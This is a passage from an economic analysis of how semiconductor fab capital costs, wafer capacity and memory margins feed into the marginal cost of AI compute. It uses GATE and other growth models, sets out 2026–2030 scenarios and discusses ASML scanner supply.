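The estimate of *c* is based on the human brain, which may perform the equivalent of about 3 × 10²² operations a year. At 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a year per dollar, that much compute costs $15,000, and the condition holds if society saves at least 20 percent of its output. GATE's documentation puts the world's gross savings at around 27 percent.

Rising fab costs would affect the condition through *c*. The next table shows the savings rate the condition requires at different values of *c*. The row for adjustment costs uses GATE's average multiple, because total spending determines how many AI workers society gets. This row assumes that the number of AI workers grows by 30 percent a year and that few of them wear out.

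| Assumption | Cost of an AI worker | Savings rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $15,000 | 20% |
| Chips cost 3.2 percent more, as from N3 to N2 | $15,500 | 20.4% |
| GATE's starting value of *H* | $30,000 | 32% |
| Published cost with GATE's adjustment costs | $34,700 | 36% |
| GATE's starting *H* and adjustment costs | $69,400 | 58% |

The capital cost of a new node barely affects the required savings rate. The speed of expansion and the starting price of compute both have large effects, and either alone is enough to push the required rate above the world's present one. GATE's starting price, which is based on the H100, is twice what Erdil and Besiroglu assumed.

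Erdil and Besiroglu call their constant price a conservative assumption, which is true for a slow expansion because computing has been getting cheaper. They also show that their result holds, with only slightly less growth, if new AI workers arrive a few years after the spending. But a delay still leaves society with all the chips it paid for, whereas an adjustment cost uses up part of the money. Their best reply would be that GATE's curve is too steep, as chip prices suggest, and that suppliers who expect rapid growth can prepare for it.

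The same kind of pricing appears outside growth models. In an article on a possible national AI project, Epoch AI estimates that $244 billion a year for three years could buy a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations at the price of an H100. The current price is a poor guide at that scale, because the project alone would cost more than GATE's figure for spending by all the major AI companies in 2024.

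Korinek's paper does not include a price of compute. It surveys the policy problems that would follow if machines could do all human work. Output in its model depends on ordinary capital and on the sum of human workers and machines, meaning computing hardware and robots, and machines can multiply without limit. Higher capital costs for fabs would raise the amount of output needed to make one more machine. Korinek's main conclusion, that labor would stop being the scarce input, holds as long as this amount does not keep rising indefinitely. The speed at which machines accumulate would affect only when that happens.

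Constant prices have a more direct effect in Cunningham and colleagues' model of when AI progress would speed itself up. In one of its feedback loops, better AI raises output, higher output funds more compute, and more compute improves AI. They assume that a 1 percent rise in output brings 1 percent more new compute. In GATE, the short-run percentage increase in new compute from 1 percent more spending equals the average multiple divided by the marginal one. At the present speed of expansion that is 21 divided by 64, or about 0.33 percent, so the loop through compute would be only a third as strong at first. It would recover as the stock grew, because a larger stock makes later additions cheaper.

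They defend this partly by arguing that output in the model can also mean the revenue of a single AI company, which can buy more chips without much effect on prices. That assumption is fair for one company but not when all of them expand together. They also leave the economic loops out of most of their calibration because they expect those loops to work more slowly than AI's direct contribution to research.

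## A marginal cost built up from fab capacity

To trace a rise in fab costs through to the price of compute, a model needs one term for the capital cost of wafer capacity and another for the computing power of a wafer. This report's own formula, below, includes both terms and combines the estimates from earlier sections. Its results are illustrations rather than forecasts.

marginal cost = (*uk* + *v*) / *e* + *n*

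| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| *k* | Capital cost of the capacity to make one wafer a year | $33,300 |
| *u* | Yearly capital charge, as a share of *k* | 24.4% |
| *v* | Other costs of making a wafer | $5,000 |
| *e* | Computing power of the working chips from one wafer | 74 units |
| *n* | All other costs per unit of compute | $1,800 |

A unit of compute here is one petaflop of 16-bit arithmetic, roughly the speed of an H100. The value of *k* is the IBS estimate for 3 nm, $400 million for capacity of 1,000 wafers a month, divided by 12,000 wafers a year. The value of *e* is for Nvidia's Rubin. The value of *n* is the cost of Rubin's memory at $15 per gigabyte plus the B200's packaging and assembly costs, with an allowance for failed packages. The calculation leaves out servers, networks and buildings.

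With these values, a wafer has a capital charge of $8,100 and other costs of $5,000. Dividing the $13,100 total by 74 gives a logic cost of $177 per unit of compute, and adding *n* brings the marginal cost to $1,977. Logic fab capital accounts for $109 of that, or 5.5 percent.

If *v* and *n* stay the same, marginal cost falls whenever *e* grows faster than the cost of a wafer. Capital makes up 62 percent of that cost at the start, so a 19 percent rise in *k* makes the wafer about 12 percent more expensive, and *e* must rise by more than that for marginal cost to fall. The required growth in *e* increases over time, because capital becomes a larger share of the wafer's cost as *k* grows. If *k* grows by 19 percent a year and *e* by 15 percent, marginal cost falls for five years and then starts to rise. But *n* is 91 percent of the total, so a 1 percent rise in *n* cancels a 10 percent fall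 in the cost of logic.

### Wafer capacity as a second stock

The formula prices one more unit of compute but does not limit how many units the industry can make. For that, a model needs wafer capacity as a stock of its own. Let *W* be the number of wafers that fabs can make for AI chips each year, *Q* the compute stock, and δ the share of the stock that fails or retires each year. Then

yearly change in *Q* = *eW* − δ*Q*

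fab spending = *k* × (yearly change in *W* + capacity retired)

If the compute stock grows at a steady rate, the flow of new chips, *eW*, must grow at the same rate, whatever the value of δ. The growth factor of *W* is therefore the growth factor of *Q* divided by that of *e*. For the stock to double every year, *W* must grow 82 percent a year if *e* grows 10 percent, but only 48 percent if *e* grows 35 percent.

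Fab spending pays for changes in *W*, so it depends on how fast chip production is growing rather than on how many chips the fabs make. Economists call this the accelerator principle, a term unrelated to AI accelerators. It makes fab spending much less stable than the compute stock.

The split between *e* and *W* is visible in past growth. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC expects its wafer shipments for AI accelerators to rise 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 82 percent a year. Over most of that period the stock of AI computing power grew about 3.3-fold a year, so computing power per wafer must have grown by roughly 80 percent a year. A good part of that came from doing arithmetic with fewer bits. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, part of its AI 2027 scenario, projects that the stock will grow 2.25-fold a year to the end of 2027, with chip efficiency contributing a factor of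 1.35 and chip production 1.65.

### Three growth rates for capital cost

The scenarios below run from 2026 to 2030. In the first, *k* stays the same. In the second, it grows by 10 percent a year, a little less than the 12 or 13 percent suggested by the estimates for 2020 to 2025. In the third, it grows by 19 percent a year, a rate that comes from misapplying Rock's law, which describes the cost of a whole fab, to the cost of capacity.

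Each scenario has a slow version, in which *e* grows by 10 percent a year, and a fast version, in which it grows by 35 percent. The slow rate is about what TSMC's process alone delivered between N3 and N2, if designers take all of N2's improvement as density and speed. The fast rate is the one in AI 2027.

In every case the compute stock doubles each year, and *u*, *v* and *n* stay constant. *W* starts at 500,000 wafers a year, compared with the roughly 400,000 that Epoch AI estimates the four largest designers used in 2025. That gives 37 million units of new compute in 2026. If δ is 30 percent, as in GATE, a stock that doubles in 2026 ends the year at 57 million units. The real stock will probably be close to that. Epoch AI reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and another year of that growth would turn the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 into 52 million.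 The comparison is rough because Epoch AI measures compute at 8-bit precision.

| Growth of *k* | Growth of *e* | Logic cost per unit, 2030 | Marginal cost, 2030 | Fab spending, 2027–2030 | Of which 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | $121 | $1,921 | $165 billion | $82 billion |
| 0% | 35% | $53 | $1,853 | $64 billion | $26 billion |
| 10% | 10% | $156 | $1,956 | $225 billion | $120 billion |
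| 10% | 35% | $69 | $1,869 | $85 billion | $38 billion |
| 19% | 10% | $196 | $1,996 | $292 billion | $164 billion |
| 19% | 35% | $86 | $1,886 | $108 billion | $52 billion |

Marginal cost rises in only one case, by 1 percent, when capital costs double in four years and wafers improve slowly. In the best case, it falls by 6 percent. Fab spending varies far more, with the highest total over four times the lowest, and depends more on *e* than on *k*. With *k* growing by 10 percent, raising the growth of *e* from 10 to 35 percent cuts fab spending by 62 percent. Holding *k* flat instead of letting it double cuts fab spending by 43 percent.

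Whether the industry could pay for this depends on timing. A fab takes two to three years to build, so companies would have to spend much of the money in the last column during 2027 and 2028. Lapedus, in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, quotes a TD Cowen analyst who put expectations for TSMC's total capital spending at $80 billion in 2027 and $100 billion in 2028. Those budgets also have to fund phone chips, packaging and older nodes, but they are large enough to cover the fast cases. In the slow cases, the stock could keep doubling only if TSMC or its rivals spent far more than analysts expect.

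Fab spending is small compared with the cost of the chips. In 2030, the industry would make about 590 million units of compute at a production cost of around $1.1 to $1.2 trillion, and fab spending that year would be equal to 2 to 14 percent of that cost.

Fab spending can fall sharply when growth in the stock slows. Suppose the stock grows by 50 percent in 2031 instead of doubling, while *e* and *k* both grow by 10 percent. *W* then needs to rise by only 12 percent, and fab spending drops from $120 billion to $35 billion. If *e* grows by 35 percent instead, the existing fabs have more than enough capacity. A fab owner who planned for continued doubling would be left with idle machines even though computing power was still growing quickly.

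The scenarios treat every additional AI wafer as new capacity, which overstates the spending in the first year or two. 정 reports that N3 capacity will reach 210,000 wafers a month by the middle of 2027, about 1.4 times its 2026 average. If AI's share of N3 output also rises from just under 60 to 86 percent, as SemiAnalysis projects, the number of N3 wafers for AI roughly doubles, and about half of that growth comes from wafers taken from phones. The industry can make this shift only once, because when AI already has 86 percent of N3 output, taking the rest would increase its wafer supply by only another 16 percent.

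### Old and new capacity

Fabs of different ages produce at the same time, so a modeler has to decide which fabs' costs determine marginal cost. Aizcorbe and Kortum modeled this for Intel's processors in *Moore's Law and the Semiconductor Industry* (2004 working paper; 2005 journal article). They used a vintage-capital model, in which equipment keeps the technology of the year it was bought.

A company pays *q* once for each unit of capacity and cannot get the money back. It then pays a running cost *c* for each chip. Equipment bought in a later year makes better chips, with quality *A* growing at a rate *g*, and buyers pay a price *P* for each unit of quality. Two conditions hold in a competitive market:

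- A plant keeps running as long as *PA*, the price of its chip, is at least *c*.
- Companies build new plants until *q* equals the present value of *PA* − *c* over the plant's life.

A company keeps making an inferior chip after a better one is on sale because the old plant's cost is sunk, so its owner needs only to cover *c*. The price of a chip starts well above *c* and falls at the rate *g* until it reaches *c*, when the owner shuts the plant. Under competition, the early gap between price and *c* is the normal return on the equipment, not a markup. A monopolist decides by marginal revenue instead of price, so its price is ε/(ε − 1) times the competitive price, where ε is the elasticity of demand. With the value of 1.3 that Aizcorbe and Kortum use, the monopolist's price is 4.3 times as high.

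In a competitive market that adds capacity every year, the running cost of the oldest plant in use equals the full cost of the newest, both measured per unit of quality. A modeler can therefore use either as the marginal cost, except during a shortage, when the price is above both.

In the model, *u* also depends on *e*. Suppose the N3 figures above stand in for *q* and *c*, with interest at 10 percent. If better equipment raises computing power per wafer by 10 percent a year, a new N3 line runs for about 11 years, and its capital charge starts at $9,700 a wafer, not far from the $8,100 in the formula. If the gain is 35 percent a year, the line is worth running for only about five years, its charge starts at $19,500 a wafer, and logic costs $331 per unit instead of $177. Faster progress makes new capacity more expensive at first because the owner has fewer good years to recover the investment.

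Aizcorbe and Kortum reach the same conclusion for Intel. In their model, raising *g* from 24 to 58 percent a year increases a chip's introduction price from $775 to $1,071 and shortens its time on the market from 3.8 to 2.1 years. Real chips did leave the market sooner when progress sped up after 1995, but their introduction prices fell slightly. The model can match this only if something else also changed, such as the cost of setting up production.

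For AI chips, the 10 percent case is the better guide, because only the part of *e* that requires new equipment makes old fabs obsolete. Much of the recent gain in AI chips came from design and lower precision, and an existing production line can make better-designed chips without new tools. By contrast, Pillai (2013) argues that progress in microprocessors came largely from the companies that make chip equipment, as a vintage model assumes.

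A modeler can price compute at the newest node or at the cheapest adequate one. The newest is currently N2, where logic costs $193 per unit if density is the only gain and $168 if the chips are also 15 percent faster. At N3, logic costs $177 per unit. The simplest rule is to calculate the full formula for each node that can make the chip and use the lowest result. The comparison should include *n*, because N2 chips can use less power and so save on electricity.

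Designers of AI chips seem to follow something like this rule. Nvidia is only now moving from a version of N5 to N3, even though N2 is already in production, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* forecast that the older Blackwell chips would outsell Rubin in 2026. The case for using the newest node is stronger in a long simulation. A model that stayed on N3 for ten years would avoid the rise in *k* but also miss the gains in *e* from later nodes.

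### Resource cost or market price

The formula mixes costs and prices. Its wafer cost excludes TSMC's profit, but *k* includes the tool makers' profit and *n* includes the memory makers' profit.

ASML earned €2.9 billion of net income on sales of €9.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a net margin of 31 percent (ASML 2026). If every tool maker earned the same margin, and equipment is 80 percent of the capital, then about a quarter of *k* would be tool makers' profit. Removing all of that profit, including the normal return on the tool makers' own capital, would lower the marginal cost of compute by about $27.

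Memory matters much more. An opinion article in Manufacturing Dive puts the gross margin on high-bandwidth memory at 60 to 70 percent. At 65 percent, the direct cost of making Rubin's $4,300 of memory would be only about $1,500. Counting only that direct cost would cut *n* from $1,800 to about $930 per unit of compute, which is eight times the $109 that doubling *k* would add. Part of the margin pays for research, so the true resource cost is between the two values.

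Resource cost is the right measure for a social planner, like the one in *GATE*, because profit doesn't use up labor or materials. It is also the better guide to how much compute the world has the resources to make.

The argument for using market price is that companies respond to it. A firm deciding whether to automate a task pays about $12,800 per petaflop for a B200, five times its production cost, regardless of who receives the money. A model built on resource cost would therefore predict far too much automation at today's prices. Profits also affect the next round of investment, and a planner model does not represent who reinvests them. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an article by the podcaster Dwarkesh and a researcher from the AI Futures Project, estimates that Nvidia would turn about $6 billion of TSMC's depreciated capital into $200 billion of revenue in 2025.

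A model that includes companies can use the price to determine demand and the resource cost to determine production, then add the difference between the two to the income of the companies that earn it. The markup then needs its own assumption, because the cost of a fab doesn't determine whether Nvidia's price stays at five times its cost.

### Full fabs or new ones

The formula gives a long-run cost, because it assumes that companies can add capacity. Over the next year or two, *W* is nearly fixed, so an extra AI wafer has to come from another customer. For that period, a modeler should set *W* from construction plans and let the price of compute rise until demand matches supply.

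The long-run cost suits questions about the 2030s better, but the switch to it may come late. Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* reports that SK Hynix and Micron expect the memory shortage to last until 2028 or even 2030. A simulation that starts in 2026 and uses long-run costs throughout would overstate compute in its first few years. Having fab spending increase *W* only after two or three years would correct this for logic, but memory would need a separate capacity and delay.

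The best objection to this distinction is that AI companies can pay to shorten the wait. Dwarkesh calls the gap between chip revenue and the cost of fabs a "fab capex overhang" and argues that buyers have so much money relative to suppliers' costs that they could subsidize whole new nodes. The article concludes that people underestimate how much supply can respond. The argument is persuasive where suppliers hesitate because they doubt that demand will last, since a customer can take on that risk by paying in advance. It is weaker where the delay is physical, because an extra billion dollars will not finish a fab next month if its scanners have not been built.

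### A single *H* or separate fab capital

GATE replaces the formula with one number, *H*, measured in operations a year per dollar. A marginal cost of $1,977 per petaflop corresponds to an *H* of 1.6 × 10¹⁹, and the price of a B200 corresponds to 2.5 × 10¹⁸.

Using a single *H* has advantages. Economists can estimate it from public chip prices, whereas estimates of *k* come from a few consultants whose figures for the same node differ by 60 percent. Fewer parameters also make a model easier to solve and check. If all the parts of the formula keep changing as they have in the past, separating them adds nothing to a long-run projection.

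Modeling fab capital separately is useful when the parts of the marginal cost change differently. It can show the effects of a scanner shortage, a fab subsidy or a sudden fall in orders. It also exposes hidden assumptions. For example, GATE's 27.5 percent annual growth would multiply *H* by 2.6 in four years, which requires cutting the marginal cost from $1,977 to about $750. In the scenario where *k* grows by 10 percent and *e* by 35 percent, logic falls to $69, so *n* would have to fall by more than 60 percent. The historical trend can therefore continue only if memory and packaging get much cheaper per unit of compute.

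The available data for the wafer side cover a short period. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes estimates of how many logic wafers, packaging wafers and memory stacks each large designer used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. A modeler could take *W* and *e* for those years from these estimates.

Combining the two approaches risks counting the same cost twice, in at least three ways.

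*GATE* lists fabs, chips and data centers as examples of the capital that its compute investment buys. If a modeler adds *W* and charges the economy *k* for each new unit of capacity, chips must then cost only *v*/*e* + *n*. Adding *uk*/*e* to the chip cost would count each fab's cost twice, once when the fab is built and again when its chips are bought.

The trend that GATE uses for *H* already includes the rise in capital cost, *k*, from 2006 to 2022, so it needs correcting only if *k* now grows at a different pace. CSET's curve, the best available guide to most of that period, rises by about 8 percent a year. If *k* now rose by 19 percent a year, the extra 11 percentage points, multiplied by capital's 62 percent share of wafer cost and logic's 9 percent share of total cost, would lower the growth of *H* by 0.6 percentage points, from 27.5 to 26.9 percent. Subtracting the full 19 percent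 from the growth of *H* would give 8.5 percent, which is too low because it counts the earlier rise twice and ignores both cost shares.

A model can double-count scarcity by treating it as both a limit and a price. If *W* is already limited and takes years to grow, adding GATE's adjustment cost curve would penalize the same delay twice. The modeler could keep the curve but apply it to the growth of *W* instead of *Q*. Values of *n* taken from current memory prices raise the same problem, because those prices already reflect the shortage.

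### What could lower or raise capital cost

The most direct way to lower *k* is to get more output from each machine. If TSMC repeated a 2 percent productivity gain every year, *k* would be 8 percent lower after four years than without those gains. ASML sells upgrades that make installed scanners faster, and says it is expanding that range. Reusing existing buildings also lowers *k*. According to the TD Cowen analyst in Lapedus, TSMC is converting some 28 nm space to 3 nm. Reuse could save up to a fifth of the capital, though the clean room probably needs expensive changes.

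Experience and scale also save time. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC now builds or converts nine fab phases a year, up from an average of four, and that it transferred N2 between sites 20 percent faster than N3. Engineers also find the causes of defects sooner when several fabs ramp up the same process at once. TSMC says that N2 yields are improving faster than N3 yields did. A higher yield raises *e* without changing *k*.

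TSMC already uses AI to schedule machines, adjust their settings and decide when to clean them. Using AI to compare test settings has cut the time needed to approve new tools by more than 20 percent. If approval used to take six months, that saves about five weeks of interest on the equipment, which is roughly 1 percent of the capital charge, or about $80 a wafer. This is far too little to offset a 10 percent annual rise in *k*. AI could do more by improving tool design or removing process steps, but these gains are speculative.

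Equipment shortages, by contrast, push costs up. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that executives at ASML, the only maker of EUV scanners, indicated in July that they had room to raise prices. TSMC, ASML's largest customer, was resisting. If all chip equipment became 50 percent more expensive, *k* would rise by 40 percent and a wafer would cost 25 percent more, but a unit of compute would cost only about 2 percent more.

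How much prices have to rise depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage increase in output that follows a 1 percent increase in price. There seem to be no published estimates for leading-edge wafers or lithography tools. ASML's plans are the nearest substitute. The company can make about 65 standard EUV scanners in 2026 and plans to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027. In July it was considering another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring annual capacity to about 110. According to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, the company can do this without new clean rooms because it is shortening its tests, converting research space to production and helping suppliers remove bottlenecks.

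A crude calculation suggests that supply is fairly elastic. ASML's gross margin was 53 percent in the first quarter, and Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) gives the company's forecast for the whole year as about 56 percent. If costs per machine had not changed, that increase would imply a price rise of about 7 percent. With 30 percent more output the following year, the elasticity of supply would be a little over 4. This is weak evidence, because margins also depend on which machines and services ASML sells, and ASML is expanding partly because customers have committed to orders years ahead, not just because of current prices.

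Output may still fall short of demand. According to Xinhua, by October ASML expected its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 not to fully meet demand, and some customers were interested in ordering for 2029 and 2030. The company has started building a second large campus in Eindhoven, but it will add capacity only later. The TD Cowen analyst estimated that TSMC wanted about 45 EUV scanners in 2027 but could get 38.

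The seven missing scanners matter more for wafer output than for prices. At 100 wafers an hour and 19 EUV layers per wafer, one scanner supports about 46,000 N3 wafers a year, so seven support about 320,000. If all of those wafers became Rubin chips, they would provide 24 million units of compute a year, more than the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025. Seven scanners would cost about $840 million at the 2020 price, less than 2 percent of the cost of producing that much compute. At the same rate, the extra AI wafers in 2030 would require 17 scanners in the fast scenarios and 53 in the slow ones. ASML's plans for 2028 would cover either number, but makers of memory and phone chips would compete for the same machines.
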